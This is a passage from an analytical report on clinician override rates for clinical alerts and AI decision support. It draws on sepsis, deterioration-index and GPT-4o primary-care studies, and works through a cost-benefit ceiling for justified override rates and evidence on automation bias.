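The best-known test of a sepsis model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It examined the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, about 7% with sepsis. At the threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, and 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

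Many of the correct alerts would not have helped. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so fewer than 3% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis that clinicians had been slow to treat. This figure only roughly estimates the share of alerts that were warranted, because an alert may also prompt treatment that then counts as timely. But it suggests that clinicians could have dismissed the great majority of these alerts without harming anyone.

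Epic has since replaced that version. The 2026 study by Tuttle and colleagues, described earlier, tested the second version at another health system:

| | First version (2021 study) | Second version (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations with sepsis | 7% | 3.3% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 62% |
| Specificity | 83% | 87.6% |
| PPV | 12% | 14.5% |

The PPV barely differs because sepsis was half as common in the second study. At a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, the second version would have a PPV of about 27% if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The studies defined sepsis differently and used different thresholds, so this comparison isn't a fair measure of how much Epic improved the model.

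A model update can change the override rate even if clinicians judge alerts the same way. If clinicians acted on an alert only when the patient really had sepsis, they would dismiss 88% of alerts on the last day of the old version and 73% on the first day of the new one. A manager who didn't know about the update might credit a training course for the drop. An update can also make a model worse, in which case careful clinicians would dismiss more alerts and might look fatigued. Hospitals therefore need to log the model version and threshold with each alert, and should calculate override rates separately for each version.

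Two studies from 2022 looked at how clinicians responded to sepsis alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and five hospitals used. Providers could evaluate each alert in the software and either confirm or dismiss it. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) found that providers evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

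Providers left 11% of TREWS sepsis alerts unevaluated and evaluated but rejected another 55%, so the override rate is 11%, 55% or 66%, depending on which alerts count as overrides. The 11% is the most useful of the three for judging alert fatigue, because providers may have given the rejected alerts their full attention. Providers who had dealt with a TREWS alert before were also more likely to respond to later ones, whereas desensitization would make them less likely to. But this may be because providers who like the system use it more.

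The companion study, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), followed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick patients were and how they presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours.

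The researchers did not choose at random whose alert got a fast answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Suppose a fast answer has no effect on survival. Half of the patients have obvious sepsis, with a high fever and a clear source of infection, while the other half have vague symptoms that are harder to recognize and treat:

| | Patients | Fast answer | Mortality | Deaths after fast answer | Deaths after slow or no answer |
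|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 1,000 | 800 | 12% | 96 | 24 |
| Vague symptoms | 1,000 | 400 | 20% | 80 | 120 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 | 16% | 176 of 1,200 (14.7%) | 144 of 800 (18.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower after a fast answer, the same as the TREWS estimate, even though answering quickly prevented no deaths. The adjustment in the real study would remove some of this difference, but only as far as the record shows how obvious each case was. Other differences could bias the estimate in either direction. Well-staffed wards may answer alerts faster and also give better care, which would make fast answers look more useful than they are. Clinicians may also respond faster to the sickest patients, which would make fast answers look less useful than they are.

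### Deterioration alerts sent to rapid response teams

A New Jersey study by Nahass and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that introduced alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the health system where the study took place, summarizes the results.

*RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes how a committee prepared the tool at the group's main hospital in 2023. The committee checked how often alerts fired and for which patients, adjusted the tool because it was too sensitive, and divided the scores into green, yellow and red. It chose to send red alerts to the rapid response team, who could act on them, instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

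Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. When a score reaches the red range, the software notifies the rapid response team on their mobile devices. It sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care (treatment to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life), or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

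| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted figures give a fall of about 24%, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit, probably because patients in the later period were at somewhat lower risk. An 18% fall in the odds means a smaller percentage fall in deaths. Starting from 23.1%, it would lower mortality to about 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points instead of the 4.5 in the table.

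After the change, 62.5% of high-risk hospital stays still had no activation. It would be easy to read this as an override rate, but it isn't one:

- It counts hospital stays, and one stay can include several notifications or none at all. The rules that hold back notifications mean that some patients with red scores never produced one.
- Staff activated the team in 25.3% of stays before the notifications existed. Some of the later activations would also have happened without them, so even an activation is not evidence that someone followed an alert.
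- A team member can look at the chart, call the nurse and decide that the patient doesn't need a visit. That is a considered response, but it may not count as an activation.

In an example of 1,000 high-risk stays, 625 have no activation. Suppose that among those 625, the software held back the notification in 150, the team reviewed the chart or called the ward in 200, the ward's own doctors were already treating the patient in 125, and nobody responded in 150. The share of notified patients who got no response would then be 150 of 850, or 18%. The activation figures are also consistent with much higher or lower rates. To find the actual rate, the hospitals would have to link each notification to what the team did next.

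Rapid response activations also affect how accurate the score appears. They are among the events it predicts, so a team that responds to an alert with an activation makes the prediction come true. At Stanford, acting on alerts was associated with fewer of the predicted events, and a hospital might have concluded that its score was getting worse. In New Jersey, one of those events became more common. Neither change shows whether the score had become better at finding patients in danger. Deaths and arrests are more reliable outcomes for judging the score because responding to an alert doesn't itself produce them, though good treatment can still prevent them.

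The drop in mortality is encouraging, but the study compared one period with another. The health system was moving its hospitals to Epic software in these years, and other parts of care may have changed at the same time. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the notifications reduced deaths, which is too strong a claim for this design. Xi (2026) more accurately describes an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

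The group of high-risk patients may have changed too. If nurses measured vital signs more often once the score mattered, the software would have caught more brief peaks in patients who weren't very ill. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die in the first period. If closer measurement adds 242 patients to the group in the second period and all of them survive, mortality falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though the number of deaths stays the same. Risk adjustment should correct for much of this, and such an extreme case is unlikely. Comparing deaths among all patients in the hospital, not just those with a red score, would be a good check.

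RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to a combination of things, including staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the notifications. The study can't separate their effects, so a hospital that bought the software without the other measures should not expect the same result.

A different score, based on nursing documentation, was tested in a randomized trial summarized by NEJM Journal Watch. Researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the score or not. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Changes over time would affect both groups, so they can't explain the difference. But according to the same summary, warning systems based on vital signs and laboratory results, which the Epic index also relies on, have had mixed results.

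### A language model in primary care

Language models can comment on much more of a clinician's work than a rule or a risk score can. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record of each visit as the clinician wrote it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

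Penda's first version of the tool gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It classified what it found by color:

| Color | Meaning | What the clinician saw |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark |
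| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the clinician could open or ignore |
| Red | Serious safety concerns | A pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge |

Yellow alerts were passive, and red alerts were soft stops, meaning the clinician could acknowledge the alert and leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the tool. For the others, it ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. The study ran from late January to mid-April 2025 and covered 39,579 visits, going by the totals for the two groups. (The paper's abstract gives 39,849, which appears to be a typing error.)

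#### Visits left in red

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one part of the record was red. At first, the rate was 35–40% both among clinicians who saw the alerts and among those who didn't, so the alerts were having little effect on it. Later, it fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

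The silent group makes this measure much more useful than an ordinary override rate. In that group, the first check of some part of the record was red in 45–50% of visits, but only 40% of visits ended in red. Some problems therefore disappeared without an alert, perhaps because the clinician added a missing detail a few minutes later. Without a silent group, a hospital would have counted these as alerts that clinicians followed.

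Korom and colleagues give three possible reasons for a visit left in red. The clinician may not have seen the alert, may not have read it, or may have read it and disagreed. The rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. It also depends on the model's assessment of whether the clinician has fixed the problem, so a clinician could turn an alert green by changing the wording of a note without changing the patient's care.

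The researchers therefore compared the model's last color with the judgment of physicians who reviewed the visits without knowing which group they came from:

| Part of the visit | Error rate if left in red | If left in yellow | If left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

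For treatment, a visit left in red was twice as likely to contain an error as one left in green. But reviewers found no treatment error in about 32% of the visits left in red, so many of those clinicians may have been right to keep their decisions. For tests, the error rate did not differ by color, and there is no evidence that clinicians should have changed their orders. The physician reviewers agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29), and this disagreement would tend to make the colors look less informative than they were.

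#### An alert that triggered the next one

Testing also revealed a fault that could easily look like carelessness in a log. A red alert about an earlier part of the visit might appear while a clinician was still typing notes. Acknowledging it counted as leaving the notes field, so the model checked the unfinished notes and could produce another red alert about what was missing. Acknowledging that alert could trigger yet another check.

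These alerts were clinically inappropriate, and the clinician's own clicks were triggering them. In a log, they would look like rapid dismissals by someone who wasn't reading. Engineers fixed the problem by stopping acknowledgments from triggering the model. When a similar tool's log shows rapid dismissals, checking what triggered each alert can show whether the tool, rather than the user, is at fault.

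Penda first planned to run the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone, so the advice came too late to use. The severity threshold depended largely on the instructions and examples in the model's prompt. Early versions gave red alerts for missing details of the patient's history that were reasonable to collect but that the clinics didn't have time to ask about.

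A new prompt or a different model can change the share of alerts that are warranted as much as a new sepsis threshold can. Penda designed the tool to make switching models easy, so it is especially important to record which model and prompt produced each alert.

#### The effect of active rollout

After the first month, Penda started to promote the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how to use it, managers coached individual clinicians, and each clinician learned their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking.

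The tool had a larger effect on care as the left-in-red rate fell. During the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it (95% confidence interval, 11.1% fewer to 3.0% more). In the main period, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3% fewer) and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two reductions in treatment errors is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07).

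The software changed along with the rollout. Researchers who watched clinicians at work during the first month found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Clinicians may have ignored alerts at first because the alerts came too late, and some of the apparent effect of coaching may have come from faster software.

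Rewarding a low left-in-red rate could also encourage clinicians to follow alerts that are wrong. By the end, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates had none of their visits left in red. They may have become very good at avoiding errors, but a clinician who changed course after every red alert, even a wrong one, would have the same rate. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspect they had generally lost interest.

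Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with a red first check also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the silent group. This suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts. Such learning can raise the override rate even though patients are no worse off and clinicians see fewer interruptions. Suppose 450 of every 1,000 visits start in red and clinicians resolve 250 of them, leaving 200 unresolved, an override rate of 44%. If clinicians then learn to avoid 100 of the mistakes they would have fixed after an alert, 350 visits start in red and the same 200 remain unresolved, so the override rate rises to 57%.

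The study did not find a clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The calls were a weak test of whether the tool helped patients, because more than 60% of patients did not respond and most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway.

### Partial acceptance

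When AI recommends a treatment, a clinician can follow part of the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to make decisions about patients with sepsis using an AI system that recommended treatments. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list four patterns of behavior from this experiment: clinicians ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it. Those who negotiated chose which parts to follow, reject or delay.

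Suppose the system recommends a liter of intravenous fluid and a low dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Four doctors might respond like this:

| Pattern | What the doctor does | Likely log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Orders both treatments from habit without looking at the advice | Accepted |
| Rely | Orders both because the system recommended them | Accepted |
| Consider | Reads the advice, decides that the patient has too much fluid already, and orders neither | Overridden |
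| Negotiate | Orders the drug and half a liter of fluid | Depends on the counting rule |

The log records an acceptance for the doctor who paid no attention and may record an override for the one who thought hardest about the advice. The fourth doctor's response would count as an override under a rule that requires an exact match, but as an acceptance under one that requires at least one matching treatment. Neither rule preserves the most useful information, that the doctor agreed about the drug and wanted less fluid.

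Hospitals can avoid this by logging each part of the recommendation and the dose the doctor ordered. They could then report, for example, that doctors followed the drug advice in 90% of cases but gave less fluid than recommended in 60%. That would point to a problem with the fluid advice that a single override rate would not show. The logs would still not identify doctors who ignored the advice but happened to order the same treatment. Identifying them requires knowing what they planned before the advice appeared, which researchers can ask in an experiment but rarely in a busy unit.

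### Overrides as training data

Singh and colleagues at Altitude, drawing on a live program for managing chronic disease, propose using overrides to train the models that produce the advice. Their method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. If a doctor rejects a recommendation and does something else, the override is treated as a comparison in which the doctor's choice was preferred to the model's.

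A doctor who changes a recommendation instead of rejecting it provides more information for training the model, because the change also shows how the recommendation should be adjusted. If the doctor orders half a liter of fluid instead of the recommended liter, the recommendation was nearly right but too high.

Doctors override for different reasons, so the method divides overrides into five types:

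| Type | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says they have stopped taking a drug, but the chart doesn't mention it | The patient data that the model uses |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The model's estimate of how good the advice is |
| Workflow | There is no time to discuss the drug at this visit | Nothing; the training data should exclude the override |
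| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient to a specialist | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer |

The last type matters because clinicians may reject good advice that they don't feel able to carry out. If 70% of them override a useful heart failure drug for this reason, a simple model would learn that the drug is a bad idea and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they give more weight to clinicians with greater skill in the relevant area:

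P(clinician prefers own choice) = σ(β × [value of own choice − value of recommendation])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is larger for more skilled clinicians. Training alternates between estimating the two values from many such choices and estimating each clinician's skill, until the estimates settle.

#### What careless overrides would do

None of the five types covers careless overrides. The proposal describes clinicians as overriding a recommendation after reviewing it and weighing it against what they know about the patient, but the medication alert studies described earlier give good reason to doubt that they always do this. The software also has to infer the type of each override from patterns in the data. If a doctor dismisses an alert without reading it, the software might interpret that as expert judgment if the doctor is senior,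 or as a lack of skill if the doctor is junior.

Careless overrides bias training data because they all count against the recommendation, whereas random errors often cancel out. Suppose that for a certain kind of patient, 90% of clinicians who read a recommendation accept it. If clinicians dismiss half of these recommendations unread, the overall acceptance rate falls to 45%. A model trained on these responses would wrongly learn that clinicians prefer to do something else.

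More generally, let *a* be the acceptance rate among clinicians who read the advice. The model learns the wrong preference once the share they dismiss unread exceeds:

1 − 0.5 ÷ a

The limit is 44% for advice that 90% of readers accept and 17% for advice that 60% accept. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample only increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Giving more weight to skilled clinicians could make matters worse, because the method partly judges a clinician's skill by how well the model predicts their responses. Suppose 30 of 50 clinicians dismiss every recommendation unread, and the other 20 read each one and accept 90%. Overall acceptance is 36%, so the model learns to predict overrides. Its predictions are then always right for the careless clinicians but right only 10% of the time for the careful ones. If the method uses this accuracy to give the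 careless group a weight of 2 and the careful group a weight of 1.1, the weighted acceptance rate drops to 24%. The next round of training would use data that favor the careless clinicians even more.

Singh and colleagues recognize that the two estimates could reinforce a shared mistake, so they propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes. If the choices it rates as better lead to worse results, they would reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is skilled. This should catch some of the damage from careless overrides, but outcomes can take months to appear. A fair comparison also has to account for differences between patients whose clinicians accepted the advice and those whose clinicians didn't, a difficulty the TREWS study shares. Singh and colleagues say that tests of their predictions are under way but report no results.

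Once a model stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so the model gets no new evidence that stopping was a mistake. The override rate may even fall, because clinicians no longer see the advice they used to dismiss. In a hospital with alert fatigue, this could remove the warnings that tired clinicians had been overlooking, while the metrics that managers monitor would improve.

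Singh and colleagues suggest periodically restoring suppressed recommendations and comparing the model with clinical guidelines. A hospital could also review a random sample of overrides and train only on those that reviewers found appropriate. Excluding very fast dismissals would take less work, but dwell time is a rough guide to attention, so this would discard some expert judgments and keep some careless overrides.

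## What override range can be justified

A hospital that monitors override rates has to decide which rates are cause for concern. Guides for managers offer fixed limits, but these differ so widely that a medication alert with an 80% override rate would far exceed one limit and fall within another.

### Published limits

Some compliance guidance on the EU AI Act treats an override rate below 2–5% as a possible sign of automation bias (accepting a system's advice without enough checking), and a rate above 20–30% as a sign that the system performs poorly or that users disagree with its logic. Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals, warns of automation bias when override rates for complex tasks fall below 5%. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* gives the same figure for settings where some disagreement is expected.

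None of these guides supports its limits with data. Censinet attributes the 5% to a handbook, not to a study of clinicians. ThinkTech acknowledges that a low rate may mean the AI is accurate, and recommends comparing it with a baseline from early in the deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. The compliance guidance offers better advice than its numbers when it also recommends basing the range on the system's accuracy and the type of decision.

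Almost every medication alert system in the published research would fail an upper limit of 20–30% on overrides. The two meta-analyses of drug-interaction alerts described earlier found pooled override rates of about 80% and 90%. The limit makes more sense for software that gives a recommendation on every case, such as a diagnosis for each scan. If the software is right 95% of the time, a careful user overrides about 5% of its recommendations. Alerts differ because they appear only when something may be wrong, and hospitals usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real danger.

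Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* describes how Indiana University (IU) Health, which had 16 hospitals, responded to an override rate above 90%. Its software fired 2.5 million alerts in May 2017. Over eight months, IU Health removed more than 100 alert rules, starting with about ten and removing up to 30 at a time. Alerts fell below 800,000 a month, and the override rate fell to about 75%. Jason Schaffer, a doctor who helped lead the work, said about 60% would be closer to ideal.

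IU Health did not derive these numbers from a study either. Its leaders concluded from the 90% rate that they had a problem, and the 60% figure was Schaffer's judgment. The fall to 75% doesn't show that clinicians became more attentive. If the alert and override figures cover the same months, the 1.7 million alerts that were removed had an override rate of about 97%. Removing them could then explain the whole fall, as in the earlier Mayo Clinic example.

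The same figures imply that the number of alerts clinicians followed fell from about 250,000 a month to about 200,000. Whether this harmed patients depends on how many of the 50,000 alerts no longer followed were warranted. IU Health's safety teams noted no significant increase in safety events, which is reassuring. But staff removed the rules too quickly to measure the effect of each one, and safety reports include only the problems that someone notices and reports.

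### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, sets no override rate. It calls for oversight that is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers should be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A single override range for all systems would fit poorly with a rule that ties oversight to risk and context.

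*Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it is to enforce a duty to make users aware of their own bias. It also argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A developer or hospital that needs evidence of awareness may be tempted to offer an override rate because the software already records one. Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), suggests checking awareness more directly with a "forced error mode" that shows users wrong output to test whether they notice.

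In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) addresses a different question, which is whether software counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 to clarify how it interprets the four legal criteria for exempting software. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, FDA warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too heavily on recommendations, especially when time is short. To counter this, the agency says clinicians should be able to review the output independently.

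Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) drew on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators for *AI Safety in Health Systems*, and found no clear standard approach to monitoring the safety of clinical AI tools. The 2025 guidance they cite, from the Joint Commission (which accredits US hospitals) and the Coalition for Health AI, includes unsafe recommendations and near misses among safety events. They recommend setting metrics and thresholds for each tool before it goes into use, and planning how to pause it if it proves unsafe.

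An override rate from an official body would still need a justification. If a hospital found one in the SAFER Guides, which US hospitals use to assess the safety of their record systems, it would need to know what share of warranted alerts the rate was based on. A rate that suits an alert warranted half the time is far too low for one warranted one time in 20.

### When an alert is worth showing

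A hospital can instead derive an upper limit from the good and harm an alert does. Let B be the benefit of showing a warranted alert and C the cost of showing an unwarranted one, measured in the same units. The benefit counts only if the clinician would not have acted without the alert. The cost includes the time and the interruption, as well as any harm when a clinician follows wrong advice. If *p* is the warranted share, the alert does more good than harm when:

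*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C

which is the same as:

*p* > C ÷ (B + C)

A clinician with perfect judgment overrides every unwarranted alert and no others, so their override rate is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of alerts that are warranted. If B is the good a warranted alert does and C is the harm an unwarranted one does, the highest override rate that can be justified is therefore B ÷ (B + C). This ceiling is 50% if B and C are equal, and about 95% if B is 20 times C.

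Unwarranted alerts may also make clinicians less attentive to later ones. If D is the cost of that lost attention for each unwarranted alert, the ceiling becomes:

B ÷ (B + C + D)

The values in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

| Benefit (B) | Direct cost (C) | Cost to later alerts (D) | Lowest justified warranted share | Highest justified override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
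| 5 | 1 | 0 | 17% | 83% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4% | 96% |

An alert that might prevent a cardiac arrest can justify an override rate that would be indefensible for one about a cheaper brand.

We can also use the formula to work out how much good a warranted alert must do, relative to the harm of an unwarranted one, to justify a fixed limit. A ceiling of 90% implies nine times as much good as harm, and a ceiling of 30% implies less than half as much. For drug safety alerts, the 30% ceiling would mean that preventing a dangerous combination was worth less than sparing a doctor one needless interruption. Schaffer's 60% is harder to translate because it is an average across many alerts. The average should be lower than the ceiling, since most alerts should do better than break even.

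The calculation so far applies only if clinicians follow every warranted alert. If they follow only half, the alert delivers half the benefit. With B at 20 and C at 1, about 9% of alerts would then have to be warranted to justify showing them, up from 5%. An alert can therefore stop being worthwhile because clinicians respond to it less often, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. The hospital could remove the alert or find out why clinicians ignore it, and the second option may be better if the alert warns of a serious danger.

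#### The cost to later alerts

D is the hardest of these values to estimate. With B at 20, a D of 3 would be a very strong effect, because it means that clinicians miss about one later warranted alert for every seven unwarranted alerts they receive (0.15 per unwarranted alert) as a result of those unwarranted alerts.

The UCLA study of a depression alert suggests a smaller one. Physicians responded to 42.0% of the alerts when they had seen 125 to 333 other alerts in the previous 90 days, and to 31.5% when they had seen 334 to 720. The midpoints of those groups are about 300 alerts apart, so each extra alert was associated with a drop in the response rate of about 0.035 percentage points. If a physician receives 50 warranted alerts in 90 days, one extra alert would lead to about 0.018 more missed warranted alerts. If each missed alert loses a benefit of 20, D is about 0.35 and the ceiling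 is about 94%.

This estimate could easily be too high or too low. Something other than exposure may have caused the drop, so D could be close to zero. D could also be larger than estimated, because a 90-day count would miss fatigue that builds up over years. A hospital can therefore calculate the ceiling for several values of D. If an alert's override rate is above the ceiling even when D is zero, the hospital can decide that the alert should change without a better estimate.

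D is also easy to overlook because the harm falls on other alerts. IU Health often responded to an accident by adding an alert, and Schaffer said staff did so without understanding the effect on the whole system. Each new alert could look worthwhile to the people who asked for it because its false alarms weakened responses to everyone's alerts, not only their own.

### An expected range for each alert

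The ceiling helps a hospital decide whether to keep an alert. To judge whether clinicians are responding to the alert sensibly, the hospital also needs to know what override rate to expect. Reviewers can estimate what share of alerts were warranted by checking a random sample of charts, without seeing how clinicians responded. If they find that 40 of 200 alerts (20%) were warranted, clinicians who responded perfectly would override about 80%.

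Even then, the rate would vary by chance from month to month. If E is the expected rate and *n* the number of alerts in a month, the rate should fall within these limits about 95% of the time:

E ± 1.96 × √[E × (1 − E) ÷ *n*]

| Alerts in the month | Limits around an expected rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 74% to 86% |
| 1,000 | 78% to 82% |

These limits are too narrow if the expected rate is uncertain. If 40 of 200 alerts in the chart sample were warranted, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 26%. If the monthly count also contains 200 alerts, allowing for chance in both widens the override range to about 72% to 88%.

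Repeated alerts also widen the range. Suppose the month's 200 alerts concern only 50 patients, with four alerts for each, and clinicians respond the same way to all four. The hospital then has only 50 independent responses, so it should use the limits for 50 responses.

A hospital that monitors many alerts will also get false alarms from the monitoring itself. With 60 alerts and 95% limits, about three would fall outside their range each month by chance. Multiplying the standard error by 3 instead of 1.96 widens the limits to 71.5% to 88.5% for an alert that fires 200 times, and would produce only about two false alarms a year across all 60 alerts. A modest change would take longer to detect with the wider limits, which may matter for an alert about a serious danger.

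The ceiling and the expected range can lead to different conclusions about the same alert. Here are three hypothetical alerts with 200 firings each, using the illustrative ceiling of 83%:

| Alert | Warranted share | Expected range | Observed rate | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 20% | 74–86% | 81% | Keep the alert and continue monitoring |
| Duplicate drug | 5% | 92–98% | 95% | Make the alert more selective or remove it |
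| Kidney dosing | 50% | 43–57% | 81% | Find out why clinicians override warranted alerts |

A hospital with a fixed override limit of 90% would investigate only the duplicate-drug alert, where clinicians are probably behaving sensibly. It would miss the kidney alert, where overrides put the most patients at risk. Only 100 of the kidney alerts were unwarranted, but clinicians overrode 162, so they must have overridden at least 62 of the 100 warranted ones.

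A rate outside the expected range is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of a particular fault. The rate may rise because clinicians are paying less attention, a laboratory changed a code, or a model update made the alert less accurate. It may fall because the alert improved or because clinicians started to follow bad advice. Reviewers can usually start by re-estimating the warranted share from a fresh sample of charts, which separates changes in the alert from changes in how clinicians respond to it.

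An override rate inside the range doesn't prove that clinicians are responding appropriately to alerts. Clinicians who dismiss alerts at random can match the expected rate exactly, so a hospital also has to compare responses to warranted and unwarranted alerts from time to time. It should recalculate the expected rate whenever it changes a rule, threshold, prompt or model.

### Low override rates and wrong advice

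When clinicians override fewer alerts than expected, they may be following advice they should reject. Several experiments show that clinicians accept wrong advice from AI, although some of the experiments make the effect look larger than it is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

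Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the flawed group's cases had errors in the recommendations, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

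The comparison group received correct advice, which probably helped them, so the difference in scores between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. A physician who ignored ChatGPT's error but then failed to find the diagnosis alone would lower the score of the group given flawed advice without showing automation bias. A third group with no AI would have separated these effects.

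*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did include that comparison. Thirteen Spanish family physicians carried out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only a random subset. The errors were the assistant's own, not planted by the researchers.

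When the assistant was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Physicians often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, so a hospital can't treat every agreement with a wrong recommendation as automation bias. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the bias, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included a correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

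Another way to measure the effect of advice is to ask people for their own answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These losses are much smaller than the estimated 28 points in the Pakistani trial, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer, though the tasks also differed.

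Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Some of the difference within each group reflects the help that correct suggestions gave.

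These experiments used diagnostic advice, and most used written or simulated cases. Clinicians may check advice more carefully when a real patient is at risk, or less carefully on a busy shift. The effect may also differ in size for medication alerts, which usually advise against something the clinician has already decided to do.

#### How accuracy changes the lower limit

A low override rate means different things for systems of different accuracy. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 recommendations and clinicians override 3% of them:

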